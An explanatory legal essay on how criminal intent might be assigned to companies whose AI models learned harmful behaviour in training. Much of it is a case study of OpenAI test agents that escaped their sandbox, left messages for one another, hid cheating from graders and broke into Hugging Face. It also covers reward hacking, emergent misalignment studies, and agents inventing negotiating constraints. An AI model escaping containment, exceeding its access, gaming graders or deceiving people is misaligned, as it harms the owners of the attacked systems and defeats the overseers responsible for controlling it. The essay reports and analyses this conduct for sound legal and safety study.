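# Corporate criminal intent when an AI system's harmful behaviour was learned in training

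## Criminal intent and learned behaviour

Criminal intent, or mens rea (Latin for "guilty mind"), is the state of mind a prosecutor must prove, alongside a forbidden act, to convict someone of most serious crimes. The United States, England and many other countries prosecute companies as well as people. A company has no mind, so courts look for intent in the people who work for it. Under the main American rule, respondeat superior, a company is criminally liable for crimes its employees or agents commit within the scope of their jobs and at least partly for its benefit.

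Attributing an employee's intent to the company works well enough when the employee falsifies an invoice or tells a driver to tip waste into a river, but less well when an AI model does the harm. A model learns much of its behaviour in training, including some that no one at the company wrote, ordered or wanted. If such a model breaks into a computer or deceives a customer, there may be a victim and a loss, but no employee who meant it to happen. Whether the company has committed a crime then depends on the mental state the offence requires and on what the company's people knew.

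### Act and mind

Lawyers divide a crime into two parts. The actus reus is the conduct that the offence forbids and any result it requires, such as a death. The mens rea is the accompanying state of mind. American criminal codes once used dozens of overlapping words for mens rea, such as malice and wantonness. In 1962 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, practising lawyers and professors, published the Model Penal Code, a template for state legislatures that cut the list to four: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Many states adopted the scheme in whole or in part. Congress did not, but federal judges often borrow the definitions.

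Suppose a man's dog bites a neighbour. This case can have several versions that differ only in the owner's state of mind.

He acts with purpose if he wants the neighbour hurt and sets the dog on her. In the Code's terms, the injury is his "conscious object".

A man acts with knowledge if he lets a dog out of the flat so that he can mop the floor, although a woman is standing outside and the dog has bitten everyone it ever met on those stairs. He has nothing against her and does not want the dog to bite her, but it is enough that he is "practically certain" it will.

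Recklessness requires less certainty. Suppose the dog has snapped at several people and a trainer has told the owner to muzzle it, but he thinks about the muzzle and decides not to use it. He has consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The Code adds that doing so must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. The same risk might be justifiable if the dog were choking and he rushed it to the vet without the muzzle, because he would have a much better reason for taking it.

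A negligent owner never thinks about the risk. He mistakes the growling for play, when a reasonable owner would have seen the danger. The Code again requires a gross departure from reasonable care, though some statutes require only ordinary carelessness.

Under strict liability, the defendant's state of mind is irrelevant. English law comes close to this for dogs. Section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act 1991 makes it an offence to own a dog that is dangerously out of control, and in *R v Bezzina* (1994) the Court of Appeal held that the prosecution need not prove that the owner foresaw the danger.

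A conviction can depend on exactly what the owner must be aware of, as *People v. Knoller* shows. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt*, a guide to AI and criminal law for practising lawyers, recounts the case, in which two large dogs killed a neighbour in the hallway of a California apartment building. There had been about 30 earlier incidents, and people had repeatedly warned Marjorie Knoller about the dogs. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder, and three courts then disagreed about the test. The trial judge thought the crime required knowledge of a high probability of death. The Court of Appeal thought conscious disregard of a risk of serious injury was enough. The California Supreme Court required awareness that her conduct endangered someone's life. None of these tests required the prosecution to prove that she knew the dogs would kill this neighbour that day.

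The Model Penal Code allows such distinctions by attaching a mental state to each material element of an offence separately. A statute can require knowledge of one fact, recklessness about another and no mental state for a third.

### How a model acquires behaviour

Programmers write the instructions that conventional software follows. The models behind today's AI systems instead learn to do tasks from data, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts. A model is a network of simple processing units, and each connection between units has a strength, or weight. When the model makes a mistake in training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make that mistake less likely. The finished weights are a very long list of numbers, and nobody can look through them for a rule such as "never lie to customers".

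Developers of language models usually train in three stages.

1. In pretraining, the model reads an enormous body of text and predicts each next word or word-fragment. The algorithm shifts the weights towards whatever actually came next. Since the text includes fraudsters' emails and villains' speeches along with everything else, the model learns to continue those too.
2. In fine-tuning, developers continue the training on a much smaller set of examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Somebody can read these examples. They show behaviour without stating a rule, though, and the developers do not choose how the model will extend them to new situations.
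3. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a grader gives each one a score, the reward. The grader may be a person, a second model that imitates people's ratings, or an automatic check such as a set of software tests. The algorithm then makes high-scoring answers more likely.

The third stage matters most for criminal intent, and the arithmetic shows why. In the simplest version, the change in the weights θ after the model gives answer y to prompt x is

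Δθ = η · R(x, y) · ∇ log p(y | x)

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to that answer, and ∇ log p(y | x) is the direction in which to move the weights to make the answer more probable. R is the score, and η is a small constant that sets the step size. Working systems add many refinements, but the score still enters as a number. The formula does not represent how the answer came to score well, or whether the developers would have approved.

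A developer who wants a model to write working code might score each attempt by running ten tests. In most attempts the model tries to solve the problem properly, and many of these fail. In a few, the model happens to write code that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected outputs, or it edits the file that contains the tests. Those attempts get full marks, so the algorithm strengthens whatever produced them, and over thousands of rounds behaviour that began as a rare accident can become common. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means earning a high score by a route that the designers did not intend. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, lists several near-synonyms, including reward gaming and specification gaming.

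An investigator who searched that developer's files would find a request for good code and a set of tests, but no description of the cheating unless someone had noticed it afterwards. The cheating is trained behaviour, which a model shows because training reinforced it. Specified behaviour is what a system does because a person wrote it into code, a prompt or a policy.

### Emergent misalignment

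Reward hacking stays close to the assigned task, but training can also change a model's conduct in areas that the training never touched. Jan Betley and colleagues demonstrated this in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The journal *Nature* published a later version in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding tasks in which the assistant supplied code with security holes without mentioning them. According to Nature Asia's press summary, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to programming about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. Some answers recommended violence, and one suggested that AI should enslave humans.

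Betley's team trained one control model on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for a computer-security class. Neither model changed in this way. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the effect, which seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant writing them.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the 20% figure comes from eight questions the original team picked for their interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, but only two of 12 open models showed it consistently, both with more than 200 billion weights. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports the effect in every model and subject area tested, at rates of roughly 17% to 35%. The choice of training data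 may account for part of this gap. In OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found that training on wrong advice about subjects such as health or car maintenance produced more misalignment than training on insecure code.

Wang and colleagues also produced the effect by reinforcement learning, using only a score that favoured wrong answers. They argue that pretraining leaves a model with many personas, some of them malicious, and that narrow bad training strengthens a malicious persona because that persona makes the bad answers easier to predict. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, describe the cause as still contested. They tested eight models and 13 training sets, and found that two models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in quite different ways. This is awkward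 for criminal law, which defines offences by particular harms, because a manager who knows that a model is "20% misaligned" may still not know whether it tends to deceive people or to give dangerous advice.

Some remedies exist, but their strength is uncertain. Schreiber and Goldstein found that the model usually learns its task before the wider misbehaviour appears. In five of the seven training runs that showed this misbehaviour, stopping early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance. Wang and colleagues restored a misaligned GPT-4o with 120 examples of secure code. But Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found that such quick repairs can depend a good deal on superficial features of the data. Their repaired model at first seemed to resist further bad training, but they could misalign it again once they matched the length of the good and bad answers.

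For a prosecutor, this research would be relevant mainly to recklessness. A developer who fine-tuned a model on insecure code in 2024 had little reason to expect anything worse than insecure code. The danger has since been published, so a developer who does the same now can less believably claim ignorance. The research also describes an easy precaution, which makes the risk harder to justify. The risk is less clearly "substantial" for small models, since many of them showed no effect.

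The experiments are also limited as evidence about a company's honest mistake, because in most of them the researchers deliberately chose the bad examples or rewarded the bad answers, and only the spread of the bad behaviour was unplanned. The closest test of such a mistake is a smaller study by Wang and colleagues of models that had learned to cheat on real coding problems. Those models scored 0% on the main misalignment test but showed more deception and more sabotage of oversight.

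### Harm that someone wrote down

In 2006, Volkswagen supervisors concluded that a new diesel engine could not meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. They had engineers write software, a "defeat device", that recognised when a car was undergoing a laboratory test and ran the full emission controls only then. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in 2015 that the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount on the road. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. Prosecutors could easily say what the software was for, because people had designed it to cheat the tests and none of its behaviour was learned.

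If the engineers had instead trained an engine controller by reinforcement learning, with rewards for clean results on the test bench and for power and fuel economy on the road, the controller could have learned the same trick. The cars would have polluted just as much, but the engineers might honestly have believed that they had built a clean engine.

The Alien Chat case in Shanghai involved a language model, but the evidence of intent looked much more like Volkswagen's. Alien Chat, a companion app with 116,000 registered users, ran on a foreign model. Its developers wrote the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before a user types anything. ComplexDiscovery's *When AI Becomes Accomplice* quotes two lines from the prompt, "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". In a sample of 12,495 chat segments from 150 paying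 users, 3,618 were obscene under Chinese law. In September 2025 the district court convicted two developers of producing obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years and the other to 18 months. It treated the prompts as their means of overcoming the model's ethical limits.

On appeal, the defence argued, in effect, that the obscenity was behaviour someone else had trained into the model. It said the developers had wanted livelier, more emotional conversation and that the foreign model was already prone to explicit answers. The appeal court took this seriously enough to adjourn in January 2026 while it considered calling technical experts. It gave final judgment on 3 December 2026. 刘 (2026) reports in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变* (Beijing News) that the court changed the offence to "producing and disseminating" obscene material and left both sentences unchanged. The report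 does not give the court's reasons, so there is no public answer to the technical argument.

Legal Daily's (法治日报) *“训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026) reports that a court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, answered a related argument in a similar case. Six defendants had rewritten system prompts and used other techniques to get past a model's safeguards, and they pointed out that users chose the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that users acted within a framework the defendants had built, and that the defendants had substantive control over the output. The judge said they had "trained" the model into a criminal tool. That word is loose, at least for the prompts, because a system prompt does not change the model's weights and leaves a text that a court can read.

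### What a company might know

To say that a company "knew" its model was dangerous can mean at least three different things. Its people's state of mind might concern:

- the particular harmful act, meaning that this model would break into this computer or deceive this customer on this occasion;
- the model's tendency, meaning that it does such things in some share of cases, which evaluations before release or complaints afterwards may have revealed;
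- the training risk, meaning that a certain way of training is liable to produce such a tendency, whether or not anyone has looked for it in this model.

The dog owner's knowledge can be divided in the same way. He may know that the dog is about to bite a particular person, he may know only that it bites, or he may know that he gave it a treat every time it growled at a stranger and that dogs raised this way often become aggressive.

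Volkswagen's engineers knew what their software would do every time a car left the test bench. The Alien Chat developers did not know what the model would write to any one user, but they had written instructions that permitted that kind of output. A company whose model learns to cheat in reinforcement learning may know only that training carries this risk until someone runs an evaluation or reads the logs.

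Just Security's guide says that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably shields developers from offences that require them to have acted knowingly or willfully. This argument is persuasive if the offence requires knowledge of the particular act, but much weaker if knowledge of a tendency is enough, because a developer who cannot predict any single answer can still measure how often harmful ones occur. The same fact can also support different mental states about the tendency and the particular act. For example, an owner who is certain that his dog bites people is usually only reckless about whether it will bite tomorrow's visitor.

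Much of the analysis in later sections depends on which of these three things an offence requires someone to know or disregard. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, provides facts for examining this question.

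## The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it run programs or send requests over a network as well as write text. OpenAI had given the agents cybersecurity exercises, and they went to Hugging Face to look for the answers, though nobody had told them to.

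The fullest account of the intrusion is the technical report that OpenAI published afterwards. OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a security firm, to validate key findings, and two AI safety research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, separately assessed the models' behaviour. Most of the evidence still comes from OpenAI, whose own conduct is in question, so what it admits is more credible than what it says to excuse itself.

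The test, ExploitGym, measures whether an agent can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. *ExploitGym* (2026) describes 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in ordinary programs, a browser engine and the core of the Linux operating system. OpenAI ran the test in a sandbox, an environment meant to keep the agents off the public internet. It also switched off the filters that normally stop its models from doing dangerous cyber work, to find out the most the models could do. ExploitGym does not measure how readily agents attack systems outside their task, and OpenAI built an evaluation of that only after the intrusion.

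Two models took part. An experimental model did most of the damage. OpenAI never planned to release it, and only a few of the company's staff used it. OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work well with other agents, so some of the traits behind the intrusion were ones the company wanted. The other model was GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of a commercial model running with reduced safeguards.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July. They then used Hugging Face users' login credentials and weaknesses in the company's systems to gain more and more access. They ran their own commands on 41 of the workers that process Hugging Face's datasets, collected passwords and keys, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied some private data to public pages. OpenAI calls all of this an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the test.

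### Who knew what, and when

The timeline's account of the agents' actions comes largely from OpenAI's later reconstruction. The right-hand column shows what OpenAI's staff knew or did at the time.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | In training runs, agents that lack a file they need try to reach outside resources. Some leave notes for one another on a shared internal service, which becomes a message board. | OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed. |
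| About 26 May | Agents get onto the internet. Some use other people's credentials to create pages on Hugging Face. | An internal team sees an agent using the message board and "instances of disallowed internet access". |
| 26 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the shared service. | OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed that day. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity inside the research network. | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and find the message board. On-call staff advise that there is no need to stop the run. |
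| 4–5 July | The shared service fails under heavy use by agents. | Responders find on 5 July that someone or something has taken it over at administrator level. They take it offline and revoke the agents' credentials. |
| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service. | Staff block the weaknesses they have found and report the vulnerability to the software's maker. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resume. | OpenAI does not say who approved this. |
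| 8–10 July | Agents reach the internet again, start a new message board and collect Hugging Face credentials. | OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | OpenAI does not report that anyone noticed. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident. | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask about its own data. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detects unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems. | Responders link it to ExploitGym and begin stopping the runs. They do not yet connect it with Hugging Face. |
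| 20–21 July | OpenAI finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. | OpenAI compares notes with Hugging Face, concludes that its agents were probably responsible, and goes public the next day. |

The responders found the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI says that on 5 and 6 July the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication were "not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response at that time". Both statements can be true if the on-call staff did not pass on what they had found, or passed it on without conveying why it mattered. OpenAI does not say which happened, or what the internal team did with its observation in late May. It concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

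After the July compromise, the staff removed the shared login that the agents had misused and blocked the weak points they knew of, but the agents later got out through a separate, previously unknown flaw. A defence lawyer would say that the responders reasonably believed they had solved the problem. A prosecutor could reply that they had repaired the software but done nothing about agents that broke out of it, and that the evaluations restarted within two days. Much would depend on whether the person who approved the restart knew about the events of May and June.

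On OpenAI's account, nobody at the company knew about the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. Some staff knew that an agent had used the internet against the rules, and others knew that agents in this test had misused an internal service. The timeline therefore contains evidence that staff knew of a tendency, but no evidence that they knew of the particular act.

### What training had rewarded

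After the intrusion, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from training and evaluation. Many included the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. OpenAI presents its specific findings about these models' training as discoveries of this review, and it does not report that anyone had measured the trends before July.

The review found cases in which training had rewarded conduct well outside the assigned task. In one, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way into the place where the original was stored, copied it and submitted the copy. The grader gave it a positive score, which reinforced the behaviour. In another, OpenAI told an agent to set a particular time for a post on a practice social media site, but the site had no control for this. The agent searched its surroundings, took full control of the machine and changed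 the time from there. OpenAI says models received rewards in cases like this too.

OpenAI also looked at how such conduct changed as training went on:

- Cheating of all kinds rose over the training runs that contributed to the incident. Most of it consisted of finding answers on public websites or in earlier versions of files.
- Out-of-bounds probing of computer infrastructure rose over one run that fed into the main model. The graph that OpenAI published covers part of that run.
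- Unauthorised communication between agents stayed at about the same rate in one such run, but the more serious kind, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share, rose sharply.

The last of these shows the risk of relying on a single failure rate. Anyone tracking only the total number of unauthorised messages would have seen little change while the messages became more serious.

Some of the training also took place while agents had the message board and unintended internet access. The leak that the internal team observed in late May therefore gave the model opportunities to practise what it later did, and perhaps to earn rewards for it, for as long as the access remained open. OpenAI says only that reinforcement of improvised communication in training probably made the message board a more obvious idea during the test.

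The test itself also encouraged the agents' behaviour. ExploitGym's creators had said that some tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI checked its own results and found 198 of the 898 tasks (22%) that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Counting each task once, an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents were also more likely to use the board the longer OpenAI let them work. The individual scores came from ordinary evaluation runs, so OpenAI may have had some of this information on file before July, but it does not say when anyone first compiled it.

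OpenAI describes reward hacking as a long-standing problem that it has studied for a decade and that affects all current frontier language models. It says that it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, but that it misses some as tasks become more complex. It adds that reward hacks are hard to distinguish from the shortcuts that developers often want a capable agent to find. OpenAI therefore admits that it knew of the general training risk, but its report contains no evidence that anyone knew the extent of this model's reward hacking before the intrusion.

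The models' chains of thought contained warning signs that people could have read. Models sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automated graders by erasing or altering their outputs, and they wrote openly about these attempts. OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. But it had focused its chain-of-thought monitoring on its staff's use of coding agents, and monitored research runs like these much less. It estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

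That estimate shows that a useful precaution was technically possible. It is weaker evidence of what OpenAI could have been expected to do in July, because the company improved its search methods after it knew what to look for. The same is true of an experiment OpenAI ran after the incident. When it gave the agents the instructions and surrounding software it uses in its products, their tendency to compromise infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 in some tests. OpenAI already had the instructions and software before the intrusion, but nobody had that figure.

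### Incidents elsewhere

OpenAI's report describes the intrusion as an outlier, caused by a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Later allegations make it look less unusual. *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026) recounts the state's claim that OpenAI's agents also attacked or misused other sites, including RubyGems (a library of shared code), the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites. California also says that OpenAI has warned dozens of other organisations that its agents entered their systems, and that some agents reached employees' names, birth dates and addresses.

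Four advocacy groups have made wider claims in a private civil suit against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites news reports about Anthropic's models. In one, officials said a model had sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to another, Claude got past a paywall to reach vote-count data in Georgia. The groups also quote a filing in which Anthropic told investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

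The groups quote general warnings from Google and Meta. A Google DeepMind paper said that human-level AI could cause severe harm, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spoke of the need to keep humanity in control of superintelligence. The groups conclude that all five companies know their systems do not consistently act as intended. Such warnings are weak support for that conclusion in a criminal case. They show that executives had thought about a class of danger, but they don't describe how a particular model behaved in a particular test.

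### The states' legal action

California had a new law on frontier AI when the intrusion happened, but it did not require OpenAI to report the hack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. State attorneys general turned to older laws instead. In August a coalition of them wrote to OpenAI demanding that it stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them safely. The main model was an internal prototype that escaped from a test, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model.

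Alabama followed with a subpoena, announced on 24 August in the Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The state is investigating whether OpenAI's failure to ensure the safety of its products broke consumer-protection law, including Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. It has made no finding against the company.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and of "knowingly developing" advanced models without adequate ones. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". The state asks the court to order changes at the company, take away profits and impose civil penalties. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing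 and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, puts the penalties at $2,500 per violation for each defendant. It also reports the state's figures of about 700 agents and 17,600 separate actions in the attack.

California alleges that OpenAI "recently admitted" to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The public has seen only California's description of this admission, not OpenAI's own words, and it is unclear what the two sides count as a loss of control. For criminal intent, when OpenAI recognised the incidents would matter more than how many there were, because only incidents that staff recognised before July, and not those the company discovered in its later review, could have warned them about what might happen next.

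California also alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. A civil complaint can leave open which occurred, but the difference would matter in a criminal case, because ignoring a sign could amount to recklessness, while missing it would be negligence at most.

California and OpenAI differ on how the company found out about the intrusion. California says that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own monitoring tool raised the alert on 19 July, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about the stolen credentials the next day. In both versions, about a week passed between the end of the intrusion and the discovery of who was behind it.

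OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI laboratory has identified. As Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Pusateri also pointed to the published reports and strengthened safeguards, and said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General. The state disputes this, saying that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. In the statement Boone quotes, Pusateri does not address the figure of 80. His main argument could also hurt OpenAI in a criminal case, because if every major laboratory has identified the problem, OpenAI knew about it.

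Alabama's investigation and California's suit are both civil. Boone also describes civil lawsuits by at least eight other states over harm to ChatGPT's users. Boone mentions no criminal charge over the intrusion. The Florida Attorney General has reported a criminal investigation involving ChatGPT, but it concerns a 2025 university shooting.

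## Whose act it is when a model does harm

A prosecutor who wanted to charge OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion would have to identify a criminal act by the company before asking what anyone there knew. If a human employee had broken into Hugging Face's servers to finish an assignment, American law would probably treat the employee's crime as the company's. The AI agents did much the same thing, but courts developed that rule for human employees.

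### How an employee's crime becomes the company's

The US Supreme Court upheld corporate criminal liability in *New York Central & Hudson River Railroad v. United States* (1909). The Elkins Act of 1903 made it a crime for a railway to charge favoured customers less than its published rates, and two of New York Central's traffic managers had arranged secret refunds for sugar shippers. The trial court fined the company $108,000. New York Central objected that the fine would fall on innocent shareholders, but the Supreme Court upheld the conviction. Employers already had to pay damages for wrongs their employees committed on the job, and the Court saw no reason not to apply the same rule in criminal law. It also reasoned that corporations by then did most of the country's business, so exempting them would have left the government with little means of stopping such abuses.

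A prosecution under respondeat superior now has four steps.

1. A person works for the company as an employee or other agent. Under the federal rule, a junior employee will do.
2. That person commits the forbidden act within the scope of the job. Disobeying orders does not necessarily take the act outside it. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a purchasing agent had threatened to stop buying from suppliers who would not contribute to a local association. His superiors had told him not to do this, but the appeal court upheld Hilton's conviction.
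3. The person means to benefit the company, at least in part. The company need not actually gain anything.
4. The law attributes the person's act and state of mind to the company.

A trained model fails at the first step. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, point out that legal agency is a relationship between two persons who both consent to it, and an AI system is not a legal person. The other steps also fail, because they concern what the person identified in the first step did and thought. Weigend, in *Forms of Robot Liability*, likewise concludes that robots cannot trigger corporate criminal liability under the traditional rules. If OpenAI's agents had been people, a prosecutor would have had little difficulty with the second step, because they were working on exercises the company had set them.

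Prosecutors faced a related problem after an Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. They found no basis for charging Uber and instead charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Mukherjee and Chang use the case to show how blame can fall on the nearest human. The case is imperfect evidence for this, because the driver's job was to watch the road and federal investigators named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. When an AI agent runs unattended for days, no one has the job of watching it.

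### The English rule

English courts traditionally attributed the crimes of far fewer people to a company. In *Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass* (1971), a shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but ran out of the cheaper packs. An assistant put out full-price ones, and the store manager failed to notice. Tesco had a defence if the offence was the fault of "another person" and the company itself had taken proper care. The House of Lords held that the manager was another person, because only those who formed the company's directing mind, such as its board and managing director, counted as Tesco. This identification doctrine made large companies harder to convict than small ones, whose owners often run the business themselves.

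Section 196 of the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 widened the group of people whose offences can make a company guilty. If a senior manager commits a listed offence while acting within the actual or apparent scope of their authority, the company is guilty too. A senior manager is someone with a significant role in managing, or making decisions about, the whole or a substantial part of the company's activities. The original list covers economic crimes such as fraud, bribery and money laundering, but not computer hacking. The Crime and Policing Bill, which the government introduced in February 2025, contained a clause extending the rule to every criminal offence.

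That extension matters a good deal for human wrongdoing, but it does not solve the problem of trained behaviour, because section 196 still requires an individual to commit the offence. A company would be guilty if its head of research ordered a break-in, but if its models broke in without orders, it would be guilty under section 196 only if the head of research had personally committed an offence.

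### The model as a tool

The simplest solution is to treat the model as a tool and attribute its act to the people who used it. OpenAI's employees trained the models, switched off the safety filters and started the test runs. They did so as part of their jobs and for the company's benefit, which satisfies the first three steps if starting a run can count as the forbidden act.

Criminal law already has a doctrine for people who act through others. Someone who tricks a courier into carrying drugs is as guilty as if he had carried them himself, because the courier is an "innocent agent". Mukherjee and Chang call AI the quintessential innocent agent. The description fits a model that a thief tells to empty a bank account. It also fits the model behind Alien Chat, whose developers gave it instructions that permitted the obscene output.

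The innocent agent doctrine does not help when nobody wanted or foresaw the harm. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) gives a hypothetical example. A program that buys course materials for new Harvard students learns from online discussions of engineering projects to order radioactive material on the dark web, and students die. The programmers did not intend this result, so the program is not their innocent agent. They were not negligent either, because they took reasonable care and could not have foreseen what happened. Some offences hold a person who commits one crime responsible for worse results that he did not foresee, but these programmers committed no initial crime.

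Abbott and Sarch's example is hard because it assumes that the programmers were careful and the danger was unforeseeable. The facts of July 2026 differ, because some OpenAI staff had already seen warning signs when the evaluations restarted on 7 July. A prosecutor using the tool theory would probably treat the restart as the company's act, which could work for an offence that requires only recklessness.

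Weigend doubts that prosecutors could often trace an AI system's harm to a reckless or criminally negligent employee, because many people contribute to a system and its learning may be impossible to reconstruct. OpenAI's review of millions of training and evaluation records suggests that investigators can sometimes reconstruct more than he expects. But OpenAI's published account does not identify who approved the restart, which matters more for this theory than how the system learned.

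### Counting the model's conduct as the firm's

Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, would change the rule itself. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he warns that companies will become increasingly immune from liability as algorithms take over from employees. In *Algorithms Acting Badly*, he writes that companies are held responsible for their employees because they control what employees do and benefit from it. He argues that both reasons apply to a company's algorithms, so the law should be able to treat an algorithm's conduct as the company's own.

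Diamantis (2022), in *Employed Algorithms*, calls an algorithm "employed" if a company has substantial control over it and benefits substantially from it. The company would then be liable for harm the algorithm causes, just as if a human employee had caused it. Control means the power to design the algorithm, modify it, override its decisions or shut it down. Diamantis thinks any one of these powers alone would make too many companies liable, so he also requires benefit.

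Diamantis has two further arguments. The first is that safe algorithms take years to program, train and test, and a company that faces no liability has less reason to pay for this work (post on the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs, 2019). The second is that the law has dropped a similar limit before. American law once recognised corporate harm only when an employee acted within the purposes in the company's charter, which might be as narrow as a particular public works project (article published by Duke University, 2021). The law later dropped that limit, and Diamantis thinks it could also stop insisting on a human employee. This history shows that the law can change, but it is weaker support for a criminal court making the change without a new statute.

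OpenAI would probably meet the test for the July intrusion. It designed the agents, could modify them, and began stopping the runs once its staff noticed the problem. It also benefited from learning what its models could do. The intrusion itself was of little use to OpenAI, since stolen answers spoil an evaluation, but Diamantis's definition concerns the benefits of the algorithm as a whole.

The test is harder to apply when one company trains a model and another uses it, because both have some control and both benefit. Weigend lists the designer, the manufacturer, the programmer, the seller and a corporate owner as possible responsible parties when a self-driving car crashes. With a language model, the harmful tendency may come from the developer's training, while the customer chooses the task that brings it out.

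Even if a court accepted the proposal to treat the break-in as OpenAI's act, the prosecutor would still have to prove the mental element. When a human employee breaks into a computer, respondeat superior attributes both the employee's act and the employee's intention to the company. Here there is only the model's act to attribute. Similarly, a law that treated every dog bite as the owner's act would not show that the owner wanted anyone hurt.

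A 2016 Michigan statute treats an automated driving system as the driver of a vehicle when deciding whether the vehicle has obeyed traffic law. That is enough to establish who ran a red light, since a prosecutor does not normally have to prove that the driver meant to run it, but it would not be enough for an offence that requires the driver to have intended an injury. The control-and-benefit test also does not establish what a company knows, for which Diamantis has separate proposals.

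Weigend accepts control and benefit as necessary conditions, but also requires the company to have been at least negligent in designing, training or supervising the system, for instance by letting it teach itself without monitoring. He adds this requirement because the traditional rule attributes an employee's blame to the company, and a robot cannot be blamed. Punishing the company without fault would be absolute liability, which he finds hard to reconcile with European criminal law and likely to discourage useful technology. He wants legislatures to write the new rule. The rule would be most useful where no one can trace the malfunction to a particular human, but because it rests on negligence, it would not establish the intent or knowledge that many existing offences require.

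### Reading intent from behaviour

Courts cannot observe intent directly even in people, and usually infer it from what they do. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), build on this practice. They argue that legal intent is a device for allocating responsibility, so courts can treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for some purposes without deciding whether it has a mind. They propose five factors:

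- how far the system acts on its own initiative;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles;
- whether its design encourages people to rely on it;
- how difficult its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is.

The researchers also ran two experiments. In the first, an agent had to build a small web server while they removed software it needed, blocked its permissions and corrupted its settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. Some agents invented budget ceilings and cost constraints.

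The first result shows persistence in a task a person had set, which is weak evidence of a purpose to do harm. The second is more useful to a prosecutor because the instructions did not call for deception. A company that had seen its agents bluff in tests could hardly be surprised if they misled a real customer.

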